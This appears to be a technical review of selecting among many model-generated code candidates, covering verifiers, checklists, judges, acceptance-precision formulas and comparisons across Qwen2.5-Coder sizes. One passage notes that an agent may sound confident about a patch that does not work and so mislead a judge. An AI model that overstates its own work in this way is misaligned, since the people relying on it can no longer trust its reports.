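On short programs, tests supplied with the problem were the best single source of information. For repository-level fixes, model-written tests closed less of the gap than a checklist that ran no code. A model-written test can fail to run in an unfamiliar project, or it can run but fail to distinguish between the candidates. The checklist also cost less, at $0.29 per task for 16 candidates, compared with $0.52 for the tests.

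Much of the checklist's advantage comes from the model that wrote it. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the checklists for its own patches, selected accuracy was about 45%, and the captured share fell from 56% to about a fifth, even though GPT-5 still did the marking. A team with access to Sonnet 4.5 could also ask it to fix the issue directly. These results show that a strong model can choose well among a weaker model's patches, which is easier than choosing well among its own.

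Trajectories contain information that patches lack, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug or ran any tests. Kwok and colleagues give an example from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks in a command shell. Two agents rewrote a slow database query to run faster, but only one waited for the original query to finish on the real database and compared the results. The other agent failed the task.

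The judge noted the difference but called it minor, so it gave both trajectories the same score, on a scale of 1 to 5, in 88 of 100 evaluations. Kwok and colleagues instead use a 20-level scale and average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. This removed the ties, and the successful trajectory scored higher in 77 of the 100 evaluations. Across the whole benchmark, with five attempts per task from GPT-5.5, the method raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%, with coverage at 92.1%, for a captured share of 38%.

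Trajectories can also mislead a judge, because an agent may sound confident about a patch that doesn't work. Raghavendra and colleagues leave them out because earlier work found that an agent's reasoning can unduly influence a verifier. The highest captured shares on SWE-bench Verified come from selectors that read only patches, but a fair test would give one judge the same pool with and without the trajectories.

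LatentSift, a filter by Han and colleagues, screens trajectories without having a model read them again. It uses hidden states, the internal vectors that the generator computes as it writes. The filter compares these with stored vectors from successful and unsuccessful trajectories on other projects, combines the result with that of a small trained scorer, and discards half of the 16 candidates. Tests and a conventional verifier then evaluate the remaining eight. For DeepSWE-Preview, final accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 59.3% when the conventional verifier also did the first filtering, and selection used 62% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is about four tasks, so the evidence that LatentSift saves tokens is much stronger than the evidence that it improves selection.

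### Whether larger budgets would widen the gap

Kwok and colleagues give only the endpoint for SWE-bench Verified, which is three candidates, and Han and colleagues make their main comparison at 16 candidates. The other three papers plot selected accuracy against k. Sunkaraneni and colleagues do so for four generators with up to eight candidates, and Raghavendra and colleagues for Qwen3-32B with up to 16.

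Sun and colleagues' curves run only to eight candidates, but the older verifiers fall behind even in that range. The R2E-Gym verifier levels off at about five candidates, and the OpenHands verifier fluctuates from three onwards. Their own selector keeps improving, which they attribute to its step-by-step prediction of test results, though its access to the reference fix is a simpler explanation.

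For GPT-5.4 nano, doubling the budget from 8 to 16 candidates raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%, a difference of one task, so the gap could hardly widen over that range unless selection got worse.

This result doesn't rule out a wider gap at hundreds of candidates. Suppose that 50 of the 105 tasks without a correct patch had a 1 in 100 chance of being solved on each attempt. Eight more attempts would solve about four of them on average, but about one time in ten they would solve one or none, so the observed result is compatible with this possibility. With 500 attempts, nearly all 50 tasks would have a correct patch, which would raise coverage by about 10 points. But for each of these tasks, the selector would typically have to find one of only about five correct patches among 500.

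Kwok and colleagues compare each candidate patch with a few early leaders instead of comparing every pair. For 500 patches and five leaders, this takes about 3,000 comparisons rather than 124,750. A correct patch can still lose if the judge prefers a patch with a common mistake.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues' results on GSM-Plus, a set of math word problems, show that the gap can widen while the selector keeps capturing the same share. They computed both curves from one pool of eight answers per problem, and a single answer was correct 49.1% of the time.

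| k | Coverage | Comparator | Gap (points) | Captured share | Critic | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6% | 60.2% | 3.4 | 77% | 57.0% | 54% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 69.7% | 5.3 | 80% | 61.2% | 47% |
| 8 | 83.6% | 75.5% | 8.1 | 77% | 62.8% | 40% |

The comparator's captured share hardly changed, but its gap more than doubled because coverage had more room to rise. The critic's share fell because it more often gave the top score to more than one answer, which happened on 56% of problems when there were two answers and 93% when there were eight. On SWE-bench Verified, too, the critic's accuracy levelled off earlier than the comparator's as k grew.

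A small gap at 8 or 16 patches can mean that the selector is good, that coverage has stopped rising for the moment, or both. GPT-5.4 nano shows both, with a captured share of 75% and coverage that barely changed when the budget doubled. A small budget doesn't guarantee a small gap, since Gemma-4-31B's gap was already nearly 14 points at eight patches.

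## Predicting where selected accuracy stops rising

If a selector submits a random candidate from those that pass its tests, selected accuracy levels off at the acceptance precision, which is the probability that an accepted program is correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for selected accuracy at any number of samples from three rates. An evaluator can estimate these rates from a few dozen labelled candidates per problem and use them to predict selected accuracy for many more samples.

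### Picking at random from the accepted programs

Suppose that each candidate for a problem is correct with probability p, and that the selector accepts a correct candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the false acceptance rate. A single draw is then both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. The probability that the selector accepts it at all is

$$s = a + f(1-p)$$

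Picking a random accepted candidate gives the same accuracy as shuffling the pool, checking the candidates one at a time and submitting the first that passes. The selector submits a correct program from position j if it rejects the first j − 1 candidates, which has probability $(1-s)^{j-1}$, and then accepts a correct one, which has probability a. Adding up all k positions gives

$$\text{selected accuracy at } k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a(1-s)^{j-1} = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

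The factor in brackets is the probability that the selector accepts at least one candidate, and a/s is the acceptance precision. Drawing more candidates raises this probability towards 1 but does not change the precision.

The table uses p = 0.02, t = 1 and f = 0.01.

| k | Coverage | Selected accuracy | Gap (points) | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 17.5% | 0.8 | 95% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.9% | 22.9 | 73% |
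| 1,000 | 100.0% | 67.1% | 32.9 | 66% |

The captured share shrinks although selection never gets worse. These tests reject 99% of wrong programs, but a third of the submissions at k = 1,000 are still wrong, because the generator writes 49 wrong programs for every correct one. The odds that an accepted program is correct are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

so f has to be small compared with p for selection to work well. Halving f to 0.5% would raise the limit from 67% to 80%, and cutting it to 0.1% would raise it to 95%. Drawing more than about 140 candidates, on the other hand, would add less than one point.

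False acceptances do little harm at small budgets. When t = 1, a selector can miss a correct program in the pool only if it also accepts a wrong one. Iyengar uses this to prove that the selection gap is at most kf. For k = 10, the bound is 10 points and the actual gap is 0.8 points.

### Problems that differ in difficulty

The formula applies to one problem at a time. A benchmark's curve is the average of its problems' curves, which can be very different from the curve for an average problem.

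Suppose half the problems have a solve rate of 50% and the other half 0.1%, with t = 1 and f = 1% for all of them. The average solve rate is 25%, for which the formula gives a limit of 97%. The true limit is 99% for the easy problems and 9% for the hard ones, or 54% overall. With 100 candidates, coverage is 55% and selected accuracy is 53%, so selection looks nearly perfect. With 10,000 candidates, coverage is close to 100% but selected accuracy is 54%.

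Real solve rates also vary widely across problems. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If it solved every problem at that rate, ten answers would include a correct one for 96% of the problems. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second generator helps less if it fails on the same problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two models would add 5 points if their failures were independent, but it actually added 1.6 points.

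This spread also affects the shape of the coverage curve. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) models the spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. At large budgets, the share of problems without a correct candidate is then proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, where α is smaller when more problems are very hard. With α = 0.3, halving that share takes about ten times as many candidates.

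If f is above some minimum on every problem, selected accuracy approaches its limit much faster than this. The remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed percentage with each new candidate. Coverage can then keep rising for thousands of candidates after selected accuracy levels off. If f is close to zero on many problems, selected accuracy may also keep rising slowly.

### Wrong programs that share a mistake

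The derivation assumes that the candidates for a problem are independent draws. Repeated mistakes don't violate this assumption. If a generator often omits the century rule for leap years and the tests never check it, that problem has a high f.

Bay and Yearick tested whether a model's answers to the same problem are independent, using five separate runs of 256 answers per problem by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 500 mathematics problems. The solve rate for each problem varied between runs by little more than sampling noise, and the estimated within-problem correlation between answers was 0.0007. Answers would not be independent if an agent read its earlier attempts before writing the next one, or if a system removed duplicates.

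Iyengar warns that duplicates and near-duplicates could bias the forecasts at large sample budgets. If the draws are independent, the formula is exact, so any such bias must come from the estimated rates.

The limit depends on how false acceptances are distributed across problems, so the average false acceptance rate for a whole benchmark is not enough to predict it. With p = 0.02 and t = 1 on every problem, a false acceptance rate f of 1% on every problem gives a limit of 67%. If f is instead 50% on one problem in fifty and zero on the rest, its average is still 1%, but the limit is 98%.

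### Checking the same program again

Some selectors check each candidate several times and accept it if most checks are positive. Repeating a deterministic test gives the same result, so it changes neither t nor f. A language-model judge may give different verdicts on repeated checks, but several judges can make the same mistake.

Let $T_r$ and $F_r$ be the probabilities that a majority of r checks accepts a correct and a wrong candidate. Iyengar shows that the limit for a problem falls when

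$$\frac{F_r}{F_1} > \frac{T_r}{T_1}$$

In one of the paper's examples, 60% of wrong answers pass a judge's check three times out of four, and the other 40% pass one time in twenty. A single check therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over very many checks accepts 60%. If correct answers pass 90% of the time either way and p = 0.4, the extra checks lower the limit on selected accuracy from 56% to 50%.

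Eight language-model judges came close to this situation on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine from randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Selected accuracy changed by between −0.3 and 0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised selected accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

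Using the judges' average rates on GPQA, Iyengar predicted a gain of 10.0 points at 64 candidates, about twice the actual gain. The predicted gain was only 4.6 points when the forecast used each problem's own rates.

### Submitting the highest-scoring program

If a selector submits the highest-scoring program, selected accuracy approaches the precision at the very top of the scores, which may be higher or lower than the average precision of accepted programs. If the scores fall into bands, let $c_b$ be the share of programs in band b that are correct, and $R_b$ the share of all programs in band b or below. The best of k candidates falls in band b with probability $R_b^k - R_{b-1}^k$, so

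$$\text{selected accuracy at } k = \sum_b c_b\left(R_b^k - R_{b-1}^k\right)$$

For example, suppose that 80% of programs get a low score, 19% a middle score and 1% a top score, and that 5% of the low-scoring programs, 80% of the middle-scoring ones and 30% of the top-scoring ones are correct. The table compares submitting the highest-scoring program with choosing at random among all programs that get a middle or top score.

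| k | Coverage | Highest score | Random choice from middle and top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 88.6% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 30.0% | 77.5% |

The highest-score rule peaks at about 70% and then declines, because larger pools nearly always contain one of the overrated programs. Treating all scores above a threshold as equal avoids the decline. Thresholds aren't better in general, because the highest-score rule would approach 95% if 95% of the top-scoring programs were correct.

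Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the highest-score rule for any imperfect score. Such analyses are uncommon, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out, because most work on choosing the best of many samples assumes an accurate verifier. For programs that are either right or wrong, the bound compares the rule with a perfect selector. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

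$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{1}{pk} + \sqrt{k\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ε² is the mean squared difference between the score and the truth over the programs the generator writes. The first term shrinks as the pool becomes more likely to contain a correct program, while the second grows because a larger pool contains more programs whose scores are far too high. If one program in 1,000 is wrong but gets a perfect score, such programs add only 0.001 to ε², yet a pool of 1,000 contains at least one of them 63% of the time.

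The bound describes the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall grows with the square root of k for some scores, but that selection by a pass-or-fail score with random tie-breaking never gets worse as k grows. A score's average error is therefore not enough to predict a decline. In their experiment with grade-school mathematics problems and a general-purpose reward model, accuracy rose and then fell for several generators.

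They also propose a selector that accepts candidates at random, with a probability that depends on each candidate's score. A separate setting limits how strongly the selector can favour any one answer, so a rare, overrated answer can't dominate as the pool grows. The method guarantees a minimum accuracy, which depends on the setting and holds for all sufficiently large pools.

### Submitting the most common behaviour

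Bay and Yearick show that if a selector submits the most common answer, its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the correct answer is the most common one. A correct answer can win with much less than half of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem, at least one answer was correct on 88% of the problems, while the most common answer was correct on 45%. On more than half of the problems where the most common answer was correct, it received less than half of the votes.

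When the most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes a vote more likely to select it. For example, if 30% of programs are correct, 40% share one mistake and the other 30% each behave differently, a vote among 100 programs is right only about 11% of the time, compared with 30% for a single program.

For code, the selector can filter with visible tests first and then choose the most common behaviour among the accepted programs. In the example with p = 0.02 and f = 0.01, 2% of all draws are correct and accepted, while just under 1% are wrong and accepted. Even if all these wrong programs behaved identically, the correct group would be larger with enough draws, so selected accuracy would approach 100%, compared with 67% for a random choice among the accepted programs. This may be why agreement broke ties so much better than log-probability in the *DOCE* comparison.

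The same rule can do worse on harder problems. If p were 0.1% and f stayed at 1%, wrong accepted programs would outnumber correct ones by ten to one. If most of the wrong ones shared a mistake, the accuracy of voting would approach 0%, compared with 9% for a random choice. If they were spread evenly over twenty different mistakes, the correct programs would still form the largest group and win the vote. Predicting the result of a vote therefore requires knowing both f and how common the largest group of wrong accepted programs is.

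### Forecasts for competition problems

Iyengar tested the formula on the programs that Brown and colleagues released for CodeContests. The data contain 10,000 samples from each of three generators for each of 140 problems. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on the public tests, which served as the selector, and on all the tests to determine correctness.

The formula's forecasts, made from 8 to 64 candidates per problem, missed the measured selected accuracy by an average of 2.1 points at budgets of up to 8,192 candidates. A power law fitted to the same samples missed by 2.8 points. With a simulated verifier that accepted 10% of wrong answers on average, the formula missed by 1.9 points and the power law by 7.6. The power law's error was larger because it kept predicting gains after selected accuracy had stopped rising.

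The smaller difference on real tests is consistent with the distribution of false acceptances. Because f was zero for most problems and high for a few, there was no early plateau that a power law would fail to predict. In a related simulation based on the measured rates, Iyengar chose a mix of generators for each budget. Selected accuracy was 2.9% at a budget equivalent to 4 samples from the 8-billion-parameter model, 7.1% at 16, 11.0% at 64 and 15.3% at 256. It rose by about 4 points each time the budget quadrupled, with no sign of levelling off. A forecast error of 2 points is substantial at accuracies this low.

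Small samples also give poor estimates for individual problems. A generator with a 1% solve rate has a 72% chance of writing no correct program in 32 attempts. Tests with a 1% false acceptance rate have the same chance of rejecting all of 32 wrong programs. Using each problem's raw counts gave an average error of 5.5 points on CodeContests. Iyengar reduced this error by first estimating how the rates vary across problems, which allows for a problem to be solvable even if its sample contains no correct program.

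### Thresholds for repository-level fixes

The formula counts a problem as failed if the selector accepts nothing, so a strict selector can do worse than no selector when there are few attempts. Iyengar showed this with 22 attempts at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified issues by an open agent from the R2E-Gym project. A language model had estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting every patch solved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting only patches rated above 0.5 solved 25.1%. The selector rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches and had no second attempt to choose from.

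A selector that submits a random rejected candidate when it accepts nothing would avoid this loss. This fallback adds $(1-s)^{k-1}(p-a)$ to the formula, which restores selected accuracy to pass@1 at k = 1 and has almost no effect when k is large. Where submitting nothing is an option, the best setting under the fitted model was no threshold for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

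Allowing t and f to vary between issues reduced the average forecast error for these thresholds from 5.4 to 2.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a power law. For the highest-score rule, the formula did worse than the power law, with an error of 3.3 points against 1.6. That forecast depends on the few highest-scoring patches, and small samples contain little information about them. Replacing the observed spread of scores with a bell curve changed the forecast at 16 attempts from 2.4 points too high to 7.4 points too low.

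On these patches, the highest-score rule at 16 attempts solved 4.4 percentage points more of the issues than the best of three fixed thresholds. A decline like the one in the example above could still appear in larger pools, but Iyengar found no public dataset with more than about 25 labelled attempts per issue by one agent.

### When to stop sampling

If a selector picks at random from the accepted programs, it can stop sampling as soon as it accepts one, because later candidates can't improve the expected accuracy of its choice. In Iyengar's CodeContests simulation, stopping at the first acceptance saved 25% of the largest budget and gave an accuracy of 15.2% instead of 15.3%. The saving was limited because most problems had no accepted program. Selectors that vote or compare scores can't stop this early, since later candidates may change their choice.

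Sampling should stop sooner when submitting a wrong program is worse than submitting nothing. Suppose a correct submission is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −C, and submitting nothing is worth 0. Drawing another sample is then worthwhile only if the next accepted program would have a probability above C/(1 + C) of being correct. For C = 4, this threshold is 80%. The precision in the first example was 67%, so the best number of samples would be zero.

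In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how penalties for submitting buggy programs affect scores on HumanEval. They used 200 programs per problem from each model. For every k up to 200, they submitted the first program among the first k samples that passed the original HumanEval tests. If none passed, the problem scored zero. A submitted program earned 1 point if it also passed the additional tests in HumanEval+. If it failed them, it lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, depending on the assumed penalty for a bug. They averaged the scores at each k over 1,000 random orders of the same programs.

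The best k was often below 10, even with no penalty for drawing more samples. When the penalty for a bug was four times the value of a correct program, the best k was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. The best k was zero when the penalty for a bug was high enough.

This happens because the problems still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard ones, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of problems are easy and 42% are hard. A sample is correct 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table follows from these figures, and its last column gives the highest cost of a bug at which each attempt is still worthwhile.

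| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed | Chance that the problem is easy | Precision if the tests accept this program | Highest worthwhile cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 17% | 58% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3% | 42% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 38% | 0.6 |

If submitting a buggy program does as much harm as submitting a correct one does good, a system should make at most two attempts before giving up without submitting. If the harm is four times as large as the good, it should make only one. If a buggy submission does no harm, the system should keep sampling for as long as its budget allows, because the share of correct submissions can still rise.

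The best k was much higher for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, especially when bugs did little harm, because their rate of wrong acceptances rose much more slowly with k. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this slower rise. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o was the most accurate. Because precision differs between models, these values of k may not apply to current ones, but the break-even precision of C/(1 + C) does not depend on the model.

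## Comparing generators of different size

In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger models have a smaller selection gap on three of four benchmarks, but selection doesn't capture a clearly larger share of the possible gain. The gap narrows mainly because a larger model's candidates are correct more often, which leaves a smaller difference between pass@1 and coverage.

### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison gives each generator the same problems, visible tests, sample budget and sampling settings. It is easy to mix sets of problems by mistake. Galanti and colleagues report the 14-billion-parameter model's selected accuracy on 1,034 BigCodeBench tasks, but its pass@1 of 48.8% apparently comes from 342 tasks. Combining the two figures would give a captured share of 75%, the highest of the four model sizes, but it would be unclear how much of that came from the difference in tasks.

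The number of candidates affects comparisons between models because small models usually gain more from extra candidates. On MBPP+, going from 1 to 50 candidates raised accuracy by 15.9 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and by 5.0 for the 32-billion-parameter one. To measure how well selection works for each generator, an evaluator should use the same k for both. Someone choosing a model to deploy may prefer to compare systems that cost about the same to run, such as a small model with eight candidates and a large one with a single candidate.

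Using one temperature for every generator doesn't guarantee equally varied pools. Galanti and colleagues sampled every size at 0.8, and Stroebl and colleagues used the same value for their models. A more confident model may write more near-copies at that setting. This could explain why the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model has slightly lower coverage on HumanEval+ than the smallest of the four, although the difference is only three problems. It is also fair to tune the temperature separately for each generator, if the tuning uses problems outside the comparison.

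If each generator writes its own tests, changing the generator also changes the tests. Larger models aren't always better at writing them. On LiveCodeBench, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote usable tests for 98% of the problems, and the 32-billion-parameter model for only 84%. To isolate the effect of the generator, an evaluator should use tests written by the same model for every generator. A team that plans to use one model to write both programs and tests should instead let each model write its own tests, since that is the system the team will run.

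Models compared across sizes should also have similar training. On MBPP+ with 50 candidates, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B had a coverage of 84.4%, while the coding model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 84.7%.

### From 3 to 32 billion parameters

Galanti and colleagues drew 50 candidates per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (3B, 7B, 14B and 32B below). The selector used visible tests first and average log-probability second.

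| | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, selected accuracy | 64.7% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 69.7% |
| BigCodeBench, coverage | 75.6% | 76.9% | 77.0% | 75.5% |
| BigCodeBench, gap (points) | 10.9 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| MBPP+, coverage | 86.8% | 87.3% | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| HumanEval+, coverage | 93.9% | 92.7% | 94.5% | 92.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, coverage | 30.3% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 42.9% |

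On BigCodeBench, the gap nearly halves as model size increases, while coverage barely changes. Coverage also changes little on MBPP+ and HumanEval+, so on these three benchmarks 50 candidates from the smallest model include a correct program about as often as 50 from the largest. On LiveCodeBench, however, the larger models solve problems that the 3B model didn't solve in 50 attempts, although coverage stops rising at 14B.

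Faulty grading may explain part of the flat line on MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues found 28 tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a comparison function that crashed on large numbers. If the same 28 tasks were among Galanti and colleagues' 378, no generator could have solved them, and they would account for about 7 of the 13 percentage points between coverage and 100%.

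The next table compares the smallest and largest of the four models. "Room" is coverage minus pass@1, the most that selection could add. The room, the captured shares, and the gaps outside BigCodeBench are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Benchmark | Model | Pass@1 | Selected accuracy | Coverage | Room (points) | Gap (points) | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 3B | 41.3% | 64.7% | 75.6% | 34.3 | 10.9 | 68% |
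| BigCodeBench | 32B | 56.6% | 69.7% | 75.5% | 18.9 | 5.8 | 69% |
| MBPP+ | 3B | 61.6% | 77.5% | 86.8% | 25.2 | 9.3 | 63% |
| MBPP+ | 32B | 77.9% | 82.9% | 87.3% | 9.4 | 4.4 | 53% |
| HumanEval+ | 3B | 77.4% | 87.9% | 93.9% | 16.5 | 6.0 | 64% |
| HumanEval+ | 32B | 85.1% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 7.0 | 2.8 | 60% |
| LiveCodeBench | 3B | 9.5% | 26.3% | 30.3% | 20.8 | 4.0 | 81% |
| LiveCodeBench | 32B | 27.1% | 38.3% | 42.9% | 15.8 | 4.6 | 71% |

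The gap equals the room multiplied by the share that selection fails to capture. On BigCodeBench, the room was 45% smaller for the 32B model than for the smaller model, and the gap was 47% smaller. If selection had captured the same share for both models, the 32B model's gap would have been 6.0 points instead of 5.8. On MBPP+ and HumanEval+, it would have been 3.5 and 2.5 points instead of 4.4 and 2.8. On LiveCodeBench, the 32B model's gap was slightly larger even though its room was smaller.

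On BigCodeBench, the selector misses fewer of the available correct programs when the model generating them is larger. Galanti and colleagues conclude that larger models make correct programs easier to identify. But picking at random also finds a correct program more often with a larger model, and the selector's advantage over random choice fell from 23.4 points to 13.1.

### How uncertain the captured shares are

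The paper gives no intervals for these shares, but their uncertainty can be roughly estimated from the number of missed problems. The standard deviation of a random count is about its square root. The 32B model's gap on HumanEval+ is about five problems out of 164, so its standard error is about two problems, or 1.3 percentage points. Because there are only 7.0 points of room, this is equivalent to a standard error of 19 points in the captured share.

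By the same method, the standard error of the change in captured share from 3B to 32B is about 5 points on BigCodeBench, 13 on both MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, and 22 on HumanEval+. These figures treat the two models' errors as independent, and the true values may be smaller because both models attempted the same problems. The three apparent declines, of 10, 10 and 4 points, are all within one standard error, so they are poor evidence that selection captures less from a larger model. Only BigCodeBench is large enough to be very informative, and its result makes a change of more than about 10 points in either direction unlikely.

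Compressed versions of the models provide a second check. Galanti and colleagues also ran versions with 4 or 8 bits per weight instead of 16, and drew a new pool from each. Including the originals, the captured share on BigCodeBench was 68% to 69% for the four 3B versions, 69% to 72% for 7B and 69% to 75% for 32B. The share may rise slightly with size, but far too little to explain why the gap halved. All twelve pools cover the same problems, so this check doesn't show how much the shares would vary on another benchmark.

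### When each model writes its own tests

With CodeT and self-written tests, the captured share on BigCodeBench rises from about 24% for the 3B model to 32% for the 32B model, and the gap falls from 25.9 points to 12.8. The compressed versions show a similar pattern, with shares of about 23% for the 3B versions and 26% to 34% for the 32B versions. But by the rough method above, the standard error of the rise in share is about as large as the rise.

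The captured share falls on two of the other benchmarks, from 55% to 34% on MBPP+ and from 41% to 9% on HumanEval+, so the results don't support a general improvement. The 9% figure is based on a gain of 0.6 points, or one problem. No valid share can be calculated for LiveCodeBench, because CodeT used separately generated candidates there.

CodeT's advantage over a simple count of passed tests also shrinks on MBPP+ as the generator gets larger. It was 6.1 points for the 1.5B model, 3.7 for 3B, 1.3 for 14B and 0.8 for 32B, and the intervals for the two largest models include zero. A team with a large generator may therefore lose little by using the simpler rule, at least on easy problems.

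### False acceptance and precision across models

Two findings about weaker and stronger models seem to contradict each other. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass the tests are wrong more often when a weaker model wrote them. Iyengar found that wrong programs pass the tests more often when a stronger model wrote them.

Stroebl and colleagues accepted programs with the original tests and graded them with the extended ones, as in their experiment with penalties. They also included MBPP, with 50 programs per problem from each model. Acceptance precision rose almost linearly with the model's single-sample accuracy. The relationship was stronger on problems with poor tests, which they defined as those with precision below 90%. These made up 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems they analysed.

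Iyengar used the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, but calculated the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that are accepted. On HumanEval it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Its rank correlation with pass@1 was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval, where 1 would mean that the two orderings are identical, and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP. Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is a different probability.

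The example below shows how both can be true. It uses Iyengar's false acceptance rates and hypothetical solve rates, and it assumes that the tests accept every correct program.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 10% | 87% |
| False acceptance rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Correct programs per 1,000 | 100 | 870 |
| Wrong programs per 1,000 | 900 | 130 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 13.5 | 40.3 |
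| Acceptance precision | 88% | 96% |

The strong generator's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass as the weaker generator's, and three times as many of them pass per 1,000 draws. But the strong generator also writes nearly nine times as many correct programs, so a smaller share of its passing programs is wrong.

In general, a stronger generator has higher precision as long as the odds of writing a correct program grow by a larger factor than the false acceptance rate. In the example, the odds grow 60-fold, from 1:9 to 87:13, and the false acceptance rate grows 21-fold. The two generators would have equal precision if the strong one's false acceptance rate were 90%.

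A likely reason for the higher false acceptance rate is that a strong model's mistakes are subtler. A weak model often writes programs that crash or solve a different problem, and almost any test catches those. When a strong model fails, its program may be wrong only for an empty list or a very large number. Training data could also contribute, because some models may have seen the original tests. Stroebl and colleagues did not investigate this.

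Precision also rises with model size in the Qwen2.5-Coder results. Galanti and colleagues report how often no candidate passed the visible tests, so dividing selected accuracy by the share of problems where at least one candidate passed gives a rough precision for the submissions. From the 3B model to the 32B model, it rises from 75% to 82% on BigCodeBench, from 82% to 87% on MBPP+, from 91% to 95% on HumanEval+ and from 51% to 58% on LiveCodeBench. These figures are slightly too high if some of the submissions that failed the visible tests were correct.

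For selectors that give scores, the higher false acceptance rate can come from using the same threshold for both generators. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would give. Tests that a program either passes or fails have no threshold to adjust, so an evaluator who changes the generator has to measure the false acceptance rate again.

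### Whether a weak model can match a strong one

Stroebl and colleagues argue that a weak model can't always match a strong one by resampling, even with an unlimited budget. If a system draws programs from the weak model until one passes the tests and then submits it, its accuracy can't exceed the share of the weak model's passing programs that are correct, however many programs it draws. If the strong model's pass@1 is higher than that share, a single program from the strong model is the better choice.

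The argument is sound, but it applies only to pairs of models that meet this condition. In the example above, the weak generator's limit of 88% is just above the strong one's pass@1 of 87%, so the condition fails. That calculation overstates the weak generator's limit, because it treats a benchmark as one average problem, and precision is usually much lower on hard problems. Stroebl and colleagues measured precision on each problem and found several models whose limit was below GPT-4o's pass@1.

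For the weakest models, the limit also depends on programs that were never sampled. Command Light, a small model from Cohere, wrote no passing program for a substantial share of the HumanEval problems in 1,000 attempts. Stroebl and colleagues therefore calculated an upper bound by assuming that all passing programs for these problems would be correct, and a lower bound by assuming that none would be.

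We can use Galanti and colleagues' results to test the argument on models from one family. The table compares the 32B model with smaller models that use eight candidates and visible tests.

| Benchmark | 3B, k = 8 | 7B, k = 8 | 14B, k = 8 | 32B, k = 1 | 32B, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 74.2% | 77.8% | 79.4% | 77.9% | 81.8% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.8% | 27.5% | 33.9% | 27.1% | 35.1% |
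| BigCodeBench | 58.2% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 56.6% | 67.1% |

With eight candidates, the 7B model practically matches a single candidate from the 32B model on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench and beats it on the other two benchmarks. (Elsewhere in the paper, the 7B model's MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench figures are 0.2 points higher.) It also ran 1.3 to 5.9 times as fast on the same GPU and needed less than a quarter of the memory. These accuracies don't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, because the 32B model isn't far enough ahead for their condition to hold. Its pass@1 is below the accuracy that the 7B model reached on three of the benchmarks and almost equal to it on MBPP+.

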